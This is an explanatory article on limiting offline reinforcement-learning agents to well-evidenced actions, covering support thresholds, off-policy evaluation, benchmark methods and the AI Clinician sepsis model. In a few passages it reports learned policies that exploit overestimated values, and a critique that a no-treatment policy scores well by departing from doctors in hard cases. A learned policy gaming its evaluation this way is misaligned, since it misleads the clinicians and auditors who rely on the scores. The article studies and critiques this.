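# Limiting a learned agent to well-evidenced actions so that people can understand and audit it

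## What it means to limit an agent to well-evidenced actions

Action restriction limits a computer program, or agent, that has learned from past records how to make decisions. The agent may choose only actions that the records show people taking often enough in similar situations. For example, a hospital system that recommends drug doses could offer a dose only if doctors had already given it to a reasonable number of comparable patients. Researchers developed such limits mainly to stop learned agents from making bad choices based on thin evidence. The limits may also help people understand an agent and check its choices, since they can look up precedents for each one. However, the limits can reduce performance, because some of the forbidden actions may be good ones.

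### Learning to treat patients from old records

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) applies it to the intensive care of patients with sepsis, an infection that damages the organs. Every four hours someone must decide how much intravenous fluid to give the patient and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The state is a summary of the patient at that moment, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The action is the pair of doses. Each dose has five levels, so there are 25 possible actions. The reward is a number that scores the result. It is zero until the last step, then positive if the patient survives and negative if not.

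A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The doctors' practice is a policy, and researchers call it the behaviour policy because it produced the records. The value of a policy is the total reward it brings on average. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that knew the true action values could take the action with the highest one, but in practice it has only estimates.

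Most reinforcement learning improves those estimates by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends it where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible. A hospital, for example, cannot go back and give last year's patients different doses. The drawback, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains, is that the learner cannot control what the record covers, and the policy it would choose may lead to states and actions that rarely appear there.

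### Why rarely tried actions look too good

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 patients on a standard treatment survived, and that doctors have also tried 20 rare treatments on 3 patients each, all with a true survival rate of 50%. The chance that all 3 patients survived on any given rare treatment is 0.5³, or 1 in 8, so the chance that this happened for at least one of the 20 is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%. A learner that picks the treatment with the highest recorded survival rate will then choose a rare one, and future patients' survival rate will be about 20 percentage points lower than on the standard treatment.

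The error comes from picking the highest of many noisy averages, even though each is a fair estimate of its own treatment. Collecting more data does not help if all the new cases receive the standard treatment. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose true average rewards are 1 and 0, where the worse action appears in the record only once. However often the better action appears, choosing the action with the higher average lowers expected reward by at least 0.075 compared with always choosing the better one. This is because the better action's average falls slightly below 1 half the time, and the single noisy result for the worse action reaches 1 with a probability of at least 0.15. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, had already proved that the loss can persist even when the best action makes up over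 90% of the data.

Gottesman and colleagues found this problem in real patient records. Their learned policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Such patients nearly always receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway. The records included almost no equally ill patients who went without it, so the policy had no bad results from minimal treatment to learn from.

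Overestimation gets worse when an agent makes a sequence of decisions. A standard method, Q-learning, estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the highest estimated action value in the next state. Taking the highest estimate repeatedly favors values that are too high by chance, and an error about hour 12 passes back into the estimates for hours 8 and 4. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the highest value may even belong to an action that is absent from the data, merely because its arbitrary starting value was high. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the resulting policies as exploiting value that does not exist. An agent that could run trials would try the overrated action, see the poor result and correct its estimate. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*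 (2020) explains that the errors build up instead when the agent learns from a fixed record.

One remedy, called pessimism, subtracts from each estimate a penalty that shrinks as the number of cases grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues use √(ln(2A/δ) / 2n), where A is the number of actions, n the number of cases and δ a small probability of error that the designer accepts. With 21 treatments and δ at 0.1, the penalty is about 1.00 for a treatment with 3 patients and 0.05 for one with 1,000. This lowers the estimate for the treatment that succeeded in 3 out of 3 patients from 1.00 to roughly zero, and the estimate for the standard treatment from 0.70 to 0.65, so the standard treatment now ranks higher.

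### How much evidence is enough

Action restriction completely removes actions with little evidence behind them. It needs a measure of support, meaning how well the data cover an action in a given situation, and a threshold below which the action is not allowed. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define an action as supported if the behaviour policy takes it in that state with a probability above some threshold. The alternative is to measure support by counting past cases.

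With thresholds of 5% and 20 cases, the two measures can give different results. In a common situation with 10,000 records, a drug that doctors chose 1% of the time has 100 cases, so it fails on probability but passes on count. In a rare situation with 4 records, a drug that doctors chose twice has a probability of 50%, so it passes on probability even though 2 cases provide almost no evidence of whether it works. The count is the better guard against lucky averages because it measures how much anyone could have learned about an action. Probability measures how normal the action is, which matters more when comparing a new policy with old practice, as explained below.

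Both measures also depend on which situations the designer treats as similar. No two patients have identical readings, so someone has to group them or fit a model that does so implicitly. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with a standard clustering algorithm, learned a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original fell to about 14%. The number of cases in each group must also change between runs, so an action can gain or lose support even though the records are the same. If the designer fits a model instead, the result depends on the model's accuracy. Mao and colleagues note that behaviour is hard to model accurately when the data are complex, and a wrong probability allows the wrong actions.

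### Forbidding, discouraging and deferring

A hard restriction forbids every action below the threshold and lets the agent choose freely among the rest. Many offline methods instead discourage departures from practice by subtracting a penalty that grows with the distance between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. The difference matters when the better option is a minority choice. Suppose doctors give drug A to 90% of similar patients and drug B to 10%, and B works better. Under a 5% threshold, the agent may prescribe B every time. Under a common distance measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance from practice is 2.30 for always prescribing B and 0.11 for always prescribing A, so the penalty strongly favours the inferior drug. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises closeness penalties for this uneven pressure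 on different actions. Mao and colleagues also show that a policy that must stay within a fixed distance of practice can beat it only by a limited margin, however good the best recorded actions are.

The hard restriction also gives outside auditors a definite claim to test, such as "the system never recommends a treatment that fewer than 20 similar patients have received." One counterexample would refute it. A penalty doesn't support such a claim, because a high enough estimated value can always outweigh the penalty.

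Deferral means that the learned policy makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to existing practice. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, proposes something similar for whole policies. It uses the ratio of how often the best policy would take an action in a given state to how often that state and action occur together in the data. The survey considers learning reasonable when this ratio is below about 30. Above 100, it advises against deploying the policy until more data arrive or the policy moves closer to existing practice. The same approach can be applied to individual situations. A hard restriction needs a way to defer anyway, because in unusual situations no action may reach the evidence threshold.

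### Judging a policy by records it did not produce

Before a hospital adopts a learned policy, it will want to know how patients would fare under it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records produced under a different policy, called the behaviour policy. The classic method is importance sampling, which reweights past patients so that, taken together, they resemble patients under the new policy. For each decision, it divides the probability of the recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the behaviour policy. A patient's weight is the product of these ratios over their whole history, and the estimated value of the new policy is the average of weight times outcome. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This introduces some bias but often reduces the variance, according to *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using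 prototype learning* (2021).

The method breaks down when a few patients carry most of the weight. The effective sample size detects this. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In a hypothetical set of 100 patient records, 98 patients received drug A and 2 received drug B, and a new policy would give each drug half the time. Each B patient has a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25, and each A patient 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. The weights sum to 100 and their squares to about 1,276, so the effective sample size is 10,000/1,276, or about 8. The evaluation of the new policy is therefore based on the equivalent of about 8 patients, and mostly on the 2 who received B. If doctors had given B to 40 of the 100, the same policy would have an effective sample size of 96. A restriction that rules out B when only 2 patients received it, but allows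 it when 40 did, keeps the agent to policies that can be tested against the records. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends the same statistic for commercial systems, where a small value makes it hard to know how good a policy is.

The advantage shrinks over long histories because the ratios multiply. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, only 25 of 3,855 test patients on average had a non-zero weight under the learned policy, and the effective sample size can never exceed that count. Even under a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, just 167 patients had a non-zero weight, since few people receive the most common treatment at every step of a long stay. Staying close to practice therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate. The usual fix is to let the policy spread its probability over several supported actions.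 *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) does this by allowing the k most common treatments in each state, from which the doctor chooses, and raising k when the effective sample size is too small.

The problem still occurs in recent medical work. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug treatment after stroke in 44,894 Korean patients. The most common of six treatments was 35 times as frequent as the rarest, and the effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort, or about 94 patients. Rhee therefore evaluated the finished policy by fitting a separate value function for it. The learner's own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from this method.

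A large effective sample size does not guarantee a reliable estimate of a policy's value. The usual formula uses only the weights and ignores the outcomes, as *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) notes. It also cannot detect confounding, which occurs when a patient's sickness affects both the choice of treatment and the result. Rhee's learned policy at first seemed better than the physicians by 0.0101 on the study's reward scale (p = 0.0002). After Rhee removed the part of the reward that patients' condition on arrival could predict, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. Restricting the policy to common actions does not remove confounding, because doctors' choices among common treatments also depend on how sick the patient is.

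### Five routes from restriction to understanding

The case for restriction so far has concerned better value estimates and better tests, which is a separate matter from whether people can follow the agent. Legibility is how easily a person can state what a policy does and predict its choices. Auditability is how well an outsider can check those choices against records, evidence or rules. A restriction might improve legibility and auditability by leaving fewer possible actions, reducing the situations in which the agent departs from known practice, allowing a simpler form of rule, tying recommendations to past cases, and letting people estimate the policy's value from records.

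Having fewer possible actions is the most direct of these. A pharmacist can read through a list of 4 permitted doses more easily than one of 25. But a reader can't tell from a short list when the agent will choose each dose, and a neural network choosing among 4 doses can be as opaque as one choosing among 25. A list that is too short can also distort the agent's behaviour. When Gottesman and colleagues gave an agent control over intubation alone, it intubated noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and intubation was the only treatment it could give. The excess disappeared once the agent could also give fluids and vasopressors.

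If an agent rarely departed from standard practice, a doctor who knows that practice would have to learn only the exceptions. A support threshold does not ensure this by itself, because an agent could choose the second most common treatment for every patient and still meet the threshold. Deferral comes closer, as does the method in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems* (Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie, 2022). It describes practice as a formula with one coefficient for each measurement, such as blood pressure or heart rate, and penalises the learned policy for every coefficient that differs from the doctors'. With a strong enough penalty, only one or two differ, and the explanation can be as short as "the new policy gives more weight to heart rate". A stronger penalty also lowers the policy's expected benefit. Because one changed coefficient can alter the advice for many patients,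 the method shortens the explanation more reliably than it reduces the number of departures.

Designers can largely choose the form of the rule. Matsson and colleagues fit a decision tree, a chain of simple questions about the patient, to doctors' past choices and build the recommendations on top of it. The tree makes their policy readable. Restricting the policy to common treatments makes this approach practical, because a tree that describes what doctors usually do already contains most of what the policy needs. The researchers treat interpretability and evaluability as separate requirements, which is useful because a rule can be readable but not testable, or the reverse.

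When a recommendation can be traced to past cases, an auditor can review them. If the threshold is 20 patients, there are at least 20 files to check, and a clinician can judge whether those patients resemble the current one. This works even when the policy is a black box, but it requires a fixed and visible definition of similarity. Counting patients within named groups provides such a definition, unlike a neural network's probability estimate.

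An outsider can estimate a policy's value without understanding the policy, given the records, the policy's probabilities and a decent effective sample size. This makes the policy easier to audit but no easier to understand. The estimate also covers only the policy as built, not the earlier choices of threshold, patient grouping and reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers of reinforcement learning systems record such choices in a public document that third parties can audit.

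### The action nobody has tried

Limiting an agent to well-evidenced actions may rule out the best action if the records barely contain it. A support threshold depends on how often an action was taken, not how well it worked, so it excludes untested actions whether they would help or harm. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this drawback of pessimism in general, noting that the resulting policy avoids poorly covered regions "even if the true value in those regions might be high". Mao and colleagues find that methods that use only recorded actions also become too conservative when near-optimal actions are rare in the data.

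Gottesman and colleagues answer that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". They argue that no algorithm will find in old records a superb treatment that no clinician ever gave, but it may find which of the treatments clinicians did give worked best. This is a good answer for actions with no records at all, since an unrestricted agent would only be guessing. It is weaker for actions just below the threshold. If all 15 patients on a rare treatment survived, chance is a poor explanation. Even among 20 such treatments, each with a true survival rate of 50%, the probability of seeing this result at least once is about 0.06%. A 20-case rule would exclude the treatment despite this evidence. The pessimistic formula from the earlier example would also rank it below the standard treatment, with a score of 0.55 against 0.65.

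How much this matters depends on how good existing practice is. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, for a single repeated decision, copying the most common action works very well if the best action makes up more than half of the records, with an expected loss that shrinks exponentially as records accumulate, but can fail completely if it makes up less than half. The loss may also perpetuate itself, because once doctors follow the agent's advice, their decisions become the next batch of records, and an action the agent is not allowed to recommend has little chance of reaching the threshold. Finding out how good such an action is would take a clinical trial in a hospital but takes only a few minutes of computing with a simulated robot, so the loss from restriction is easiest to measure in simulation.

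## Control benchmarks: safer choices from an unreadable network

Most research on action restriction uses simulated robots, because a bad policy there wastes only computing time. The usual test is D4RL, a public collection of recorded data. In many of its tasks, a simulated body, such as a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker, has to move forward without falling. The state is a list of joint angles and speeds, and the action is a list of forces, one for each motor. Researchers train a policy only on the recorded data, then run it in the simulator and score it on a scale where 0 is the level of random movement and 100 is the level of an expert policy.

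### Choosing among actions that resemble the data

Batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, was an early method of this kind. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) developed it in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* after an experiment in which two agents learned from identical data by the same algorithm. One agent produced the data by controlling the simulated robot. The other only received copies, so it could not correct its overestimates, and it performed much worse in every trial.

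BCQ lets the agent consider only actions that resemble recorded ones. A neural network trained to imitate the record proposes several actions for the current state, and a second network adjusts each proposal within a fixed range, in case a nearby action is better. A value network then estimates the long-term reward of each adjusted proposal, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. When BCQ estimates the next state's value during training, it also takes the maximum over the proposals only, so an action far from anything in the data cannot pass an inflated value back to earlier steps. A fourth network makes a second estimate of each value, and BCQ gives more weight to the lower of the two.

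The number of proposals and the range of adjustment determine how tightly BCQ is limited. It copies the recorded behavior when it has one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when both are unlimited.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a simplified version of BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state, provided that the same action in the same state always has the same result. One past case is then enough evidence of what an action does. The proof does not apply to patients, who can respond differently to the same dose. In the robot experiments, BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task. It did especially well on recordings of an expert whose actions the researchers had replaced with random ones 30% of the time. On clean expert recordings, simply copying the expert's actions worked better than BCQ.

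Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simplified the method for tasks with a short list of possible actions, such as Atari video games. This version needs no proposals, because the imitating network can give a probability for every action on the list. The agent may take action a in state s only if

p(a|s) / (highest probability of any action in s) > τ

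The researchers set the threshold τ to 0.3. If the most common action has a probability of 60%, any other action needs more than 18%, so at most three actions can pass. If the most common action has a probability of 20%, the others need more than 6%. Because the threshold is relative, the most common action always passes and the agent never defers, even in a state so unusual that no action has much evidence behind it.

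In the Atari experiments, the behaviour policy took its preferred action at least 80% of the time and otherwise moved at random. Any other action would have needed a probability above 24% to pass this limit, but all the others together had at most 20%. With an accurate imitating network, the agent could therefore only have copied the preferred action. The results fit this, since BCQ beat the other methods in all nine games but in most of them only matched the behaviour policy with the random moves removed. Fujimoto and colleagues called this "closer to robust imitation" than to real learning from the data.

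A relative threshold also affects legibility, because it permits fewer actions where past behaviour was consistent than where it varied. The agent is therefore easiest to predict in situations where a person who knew past practice could already have predicted its actions.

### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, forbids nothing. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead changed how the agent learns its value estimates, by adding a penalty to the usual training error:

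α × (average estimated value of the actions the agent favours − average estimated value of the recorded actions)

Training makes this penalty small by pushing down the values of favoured actions and pushing up the values of recorded ones. For an action that is common in both groups, the two pushes largely cancel out. For an action that the agent favours but the record rarely contains, only the downward push remains. If the values are stored in a simple table, each update lowers the estimate for an action by

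α × (π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1)

where π is the learned policy and π_β is the behaviour policy. Suppose the agent always takes an action that makes up 5% of the record in that state. The ratio is 20, and the estimate falls by 19α. If the agent always takes an action that makes up 95% of the record, the estimate falls by only about 0.05α.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy does not exceed its true value. This makes the value estimates safer but does not produce a list of permitted actions. They also showed that CQL amounts to maximising reward in the recorded data minus a penalty for differing from the behaviour policy. CQL therefore favours common actions even though it never builds a model of past behaviour.

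CQL scored much higher than the earlier methods it was compared with on data that mixed good and bad behaviour. On hopper recordings that combined random and expert movement, it scored 110.5, while the best earlier method scored 11.1. On similar walker recordings, the scores were 91.1 and 2.7. BCQ and CQL became standard points of comparison, and researchers later tried both on patient data.

### Staying close or staying within the data

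A penalty for distance from past practice is a closeness constraint. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a support constraint restricts which actions the agent may take but not how often it takes them.

Suppose that in one state, the recorded action is a good one 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, and that the good action is worth 1 point more. A common closeness method multiplies each recorded probability by a factor that grows with the action's value, here e¹, or about 2.72, for the good action and 1 for the bad one. After the results are rescaled to add up to 100%, the agent takes the good action 23% of the time. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a support-based rule that divides out the recorded probabilities, leaving only the factors 2.72 and 1. With the same data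 and value estimates, an agent using this rule takes the good action 73% of the time.

*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows the problem in a small grid where an agent can move only right or down. A single zigzag path leads to the goal, and any wrong move ends the attempt. The behaviour policy becomes less likely to make the correct move as it nears the goal. After training on a million recorded steps, an agent with a closeness penalty showed the same decline. A second agent, whose penalty was larger for rarer actions, did well early on the path but poorly where the correct move was rare.

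Small errors of this kind compound along a path. Suppose a path has nine moves, and the behaviour policy makes the correct move 90% of the time at the first, 80% at the second, and so on down to 10% at the last. An agent that copied these probabilities would reach the goal about once in 2,800 attempts. An agent limited only by a 5% support threshold could make the correct move every time, because even the rarest correct move has 10% support.

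A closeness penalty can also be too loose. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that such a penalty restricts the agent's choices within the data but does not strictly keep the agent there. Its method builds the limit into the policy. The network can output only numbers between −1 and 1, and a formula maps them onto the range that a model of the data covers. However, the range applies to a compressed code for actions that the model has learned, so a person could not read the permitted forces from it.

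The word "support" can also be misleading, because in many papers it covers any action with a probability above zero under the behaviour policy. A single past case meets that definition, so a policy can satisfy a support constraint and still choose actions with almost no evidence behind them. To limit the policy to well-evidenced actions, the constraint needs a threshold well above zero.

### What too tight a limit costs

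The averages below come from the results in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced OSC. OSC applies one fixed penalty to actions below a support threshold and none to actions above it. SPOT, from *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), penalises rarer actions more heavily. IQL, or implicit Q-learning, learns values from recorded actions only. Behaviour cloning copies the behaviour policy, which is the strictest possible limit. In the maze tasks, a four-legged robot has to find its way to a goal and gets a reward only when it arrives.

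| Method | Year | Average over 9 movement datasets | Average over 6 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | 52 | 15 |
| BCQ | 2018 | 67 | 24 |
| CQL | 2020 | 78 | 36 |
| IQL | 2021 | 77 | 63 |
| SPOT | 2022 | 86 | 60 |
| OSC | 2025 | 91 | 62 |

Copying scores an average of 39 points lower than OSC on the movement tasks, but a tight limit lowers scores little when the recorded behaviour was good. On hopper recordings that include a learner's early, clumsy attempts, copying scores 18 and OSC about 100. On walker recordings that include expert movement, copying scores 107.5 and OSC 117.7.

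Having no limit can be even worse than copying. On an earlier version of the hopper data from a moderately skilled policy, a standard method with no limit scored 0.8 and copying scored 29.0, according to figures Kumar and colleagues took from the benchmark's creators. The best setting therefore lies between the extremes, as experiments with OSC's threshold on walker data confirmed. A loose threshold allowed rare actions with unreliable value estimates, and a strict one excluded actions that might have been the best. The gap of about 5 points between SPOT and OSC on the movement tasks comes partly from removing the pressure towards common actions inside the support and partly from a better model of past behaviour.

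Comparisons between papers need some caution. CQL scores 36 on the mazes in the table, but it averages 59 in a 2023 comparison that took its CQL scores from an updated version of the original paper. This difference is larger than many of the improvements reported for new methods.

Researchers were still improving both approaches in 2026. *PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026) added a support constraint to IQL and reported the best overall results on the D4RL and NeoRL2 benchmarks. *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the weight of the constraint and beat earlier methods on most D4RL tasks. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) returned to the approach of CQL. Its method learns from several consecutive recorded steps at a time, which draws the value estimates towards those of the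 behaviour policy. The estimates are less pessimistic than those of earlier conservative methods, and the method clearly outperformed those that learn from single steps. The trend since BCQ has been to give agents as much freedom as the data can safely support, which raises scores but does not by itself make an agent's behaviour simpler.

### Policies that rule actions out completely

Most policies for robot control choose each force from a bell curve, which gives every possible action at least a tiny probability. A sparse policy gives exactly zero probability to all actions outside a certain range. Zhu, Wang and Nagai (2025), in *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization*, used a curve whose height at action a is proportional to

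1 − (a − μ)² / 2σ²

and is zero wherever this expression would be negative. Here μ is the centre of the curve and σ sets its width. The permitted range extends about 1.41σ on either side of the centre. With a centre of 50 mg and σ at 5 mg, for example, the policy could choose any dose from about 43 to 57 mg and would never choose one outside that range.

Such a policy is hard to train on a fixed record. Standard methods use the logarithm of the probability that the learned policy gives to each recorded action. If a recorded action lies outside the policy's range, that probability is zero and the logarithm is undefined. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two policy networks. The "fat" network gives every action some probability and learns from the record. The "thin" network has a limited range, learns from the fat one, and makes the decisions. A million training steps took about 15 hours,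 compared with 6 to 8.5 hours for three other methods.

On the movement tasks, the thin policy performed about as well as the best unrestricted policies and sometimes better. It also scored highest in a drug-dosing simulation. There it learned from 50 simulated patient histories of 24 steps each and settled on a narrow range of doses. The reward in that simulation included a penalty for dangerous doses, so the score measures safety only as the designers defined it.

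A narrow range makes a single decision easy to audit, because anyone can check whether the dose falls between two numbers. But it does not limit the agent to well-evidenced actions. The doses in the simulated data were drawn uniformly from a wide range, so no part of that range had more evidence than another. The thin policy excluded doses because they were far from its learned centre, and a policy could be just as narrow around a dose that almost nobody had tried. The network also sets a new centre and width for every state, so a reader cannot infer one patient's range from another's.

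### A budget of departures and a dial for the user

Two methods let users adjust the limit in terms they can understand. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor, 2023) limits how many times an agent may depart from the behaviour policy in one run. Its method, BCOL, learns a separate value for each remaining budget. At every step, it compares the value of following past behaviour and keeping the budget with the value of choosing freely and having one fewer departure left. When the budget reaches zero, the agent follows past behaviour until the run ends.

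On the movement tasks, where a run lasts up to 1,000 steps, a single departure brought the agent roughly level with IQL, which averaged 77. With 10 departures, the agent averaged 83. The mazes needed more departures; with a budget of 50, the agent averaged 66 and typically used between 20 and 46, depending on the maze. Using the same budget at random moments gave worse results than planning when to depart. The researchers concluded that the movement tasks strongly favour imitation, so other tasks may need more departures.

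A budget is useful to an auditor because it is easy to state, for example as at most 10 departures from past practice in 1,000 decisions, and BCOL cannot exceed it. A reviewer could examine those 10 decisions and skip the rest. The researchers also argued that a budget makes decisions easier to explain than an abstract penalty weight does, but they did not test this with users.

BCOL limits the number of departures but not the evidence for each one, so an agent could use its budget on actions nobody had tried. A support threshold would rule those actions out. The agent's choice also depends on how much of the budget is left, so it may act differently in the same situation early and late in a run. A person who sees only the situation cannot predict which action it will take.

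*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2022) presents LION, a method that lets the user adjust how closely a trained policy follows past behaviour. LION trains a single policy that takes a number λ between 0 and 1 as an extra input, and λ changes at random between simulated runs during training. The training objective is λ times the predicted reward, minus (1 − λ) times the squared distance from the behaviour policy's action, so at 0 the policy imitates past behaviour and at 1 it maximises predicted reward alone. The user starts at 0, checks that the system behaves as it always has, then raises λ in small steps.

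The researchers tested LION on 16 datasets from a simulated industrial plant. As they raised the dial setting, the policy moved steadily further from past behaviour. Performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell, so a user could find the best setting by stopping when results got worse. At its best setting, LION matched or beat the leading methods of the time on 13 of the 16 datasets. When they used an older method to train a separate policy for each setting, small changes in the setting often produced very different behaviour.

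They also simulated an operator who raised the dial by 0.05 at a time and stopped at the first drop in performance. With data from a bad controller, the operator reached 1. With data from a mediocre controller that never experimented, the operator stopped at 0.2. The right amount of restriction thus varied widely with the quality and variety of past behaviour, and the operator found it only by running the policy. That may be acceptable in a factory, where results can arrive within minutes, but in a hospital it would mean adjusting the dial on patients and waiting days or weeks for results. *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (2023), a follow-up to LION, studies how to set the dial automatically, which would save effort but remove the human control the dial was meant to provide.

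### Whether the policies became easier to understand

None of these methods came with a test of whether people understood the resulting policy. The main experiments measured rewards, and some also measured the accuracy of value estimates or computing time. Swazinna and colleagues argued that staying close to a familiar policy builds trust, but they used a simple stopping rule in place of a human operator. No one asked engineers to predict what a restricted agent would do next, or to find a fault in it.

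For BCQ on Atari games, researchers could easily have counted how many actions pass the threshold in each state, or how often only one does. They could also have tested whether a short decision tree reproduces a restricted policy better than it reproduces an unrestricted one. A restricted policy might do well on such tests, especially where past behaviour was consistent, but benchmark scores do not show whether it would.

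In all of these methods, the policy is still a neural network or a choice among the outputs of several. The limit often depends on another network. BCQ uses one to propose actions, BCOL has to estimate the behaviour policy when it is unknown, and OSC uses a diffusion model to judge how common an action is. An auditor who asked why OSC treated an action as well-evidenced would get a number from this model, not a list of past cases. OSC also turns its threshold into a penalty during training, and a high enough value estimate could still outweigh that penalty.

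A sharp limit depends even more on the accuracy of that second network. An action just above OSC's threshold gets almost no penalty and one just below gets nearly all of it, so a small error in the estimated probability can reverse the result. OSC's scores fell on many datasets when a less accurate model replaced the diffusion model. A sharp limit gives an auditor a clear answer about each action, but that answer is only as reliable as the model's estimate, and the auditor cannot read the model.

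In robot control, motor forces vary continuously, so the record almost never contains exactly the same action twice, and designers need a model to determine which actions count as similar. When there are only a few possible actions and situations are grouped in a fixed way, designers can count past cases directly, as the methods SPIBB and DPRL do, and an auditor can repeat the count.

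## Sepsis treatment: 25 dose combinations or one yes-or-no choice

Drug doses vary continuously, but a designer can sort them into a few levels or ask only whether to give a drug at all. For sepsis, the AI Clinician (2018) chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The model in the Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock study (OVISS, 2025) chose only when to start one drug, vasopressin. Both models learned from intensive care records, and critics raised some of the same objections to both.

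### A treatment for each of 750 states

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built the AI Clinician from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston teaching hospital. They split as much as 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and used a clustering algorithm to group the steps into 750 states based on 48 variables. Each treatment had five levels, one for no dose and four that each covered a quarter of the doses doctors had given. The agent received 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died.

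The finished policy is a table of 750 rows, each giving one pair of doses. Anyone could print it, but the rows have no names a doctor would recognise. Each row stands for a mixture of readings that the algorithm grouped together, so a doctor would need the program to find a patient's row.

The 750 states and 25 actions form 18,750 combinations. The training data held roughly 200,000 steps, or about 10 per combination on average. The researchers therefore excluded any transition (a state, an action and the state that followed) that occurred fewer than five times. They described the result as the best treatment among those that clinicians chose relatively often.

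Taken literally, however, this filter counts how often a treatment led to each next state, not how often doctors gave it. If doctors gave a treatment 40 times in one state and two patients then moved to each of 20 different states, every transition would fall below five and the filter would remove the treatment. A treatment with only six cases can stay if five of those patients moved to the same state. The filter could also hide harm. If 4 of 50 patients died in the step after a treatment and the other 46 moved to a few common states, the calculation would leave out the deaths.

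*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) later reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. Allowing only actions that met this threshold would have changed the advice in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total. The threshold would not have been strict, since a doctor picking at random among the 25 actions would choose each one 4% of the time.

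### High scores for giving no treatment

The team tested the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, the policy's median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time, and it would have given less fluid than they did. Patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

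The researchers estimated the policy's value with a form of importance sampling. To avoid discarding every patient whose doctors had departed from the policy's advice, they assumed that the policy would take its recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% evenly among the other 24 actions. A disagreement still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than an agreement would, if doctors chose the two actions equally often (0.99 divided by 0.01/24). A patient with two disagreements therefore has almost no effect on the estimate.

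Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 versions of the original paper's model, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. They argued that the evaluation mostly ignores very sick patients when the policy disagrees with their doctors, so an agent can score well by acting differently from the doctors in hard cases.

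Komorowski and colleagues replied that only the healthiest patients go without both treatments, so the no-treatment policy's score reflects those patients alone. They said their own policy did not benefit in this way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. They thereby answered the charge that the AI Clinician scores well by withholding treatment, but they did not show that the few patients who carry most of the weight are typical.

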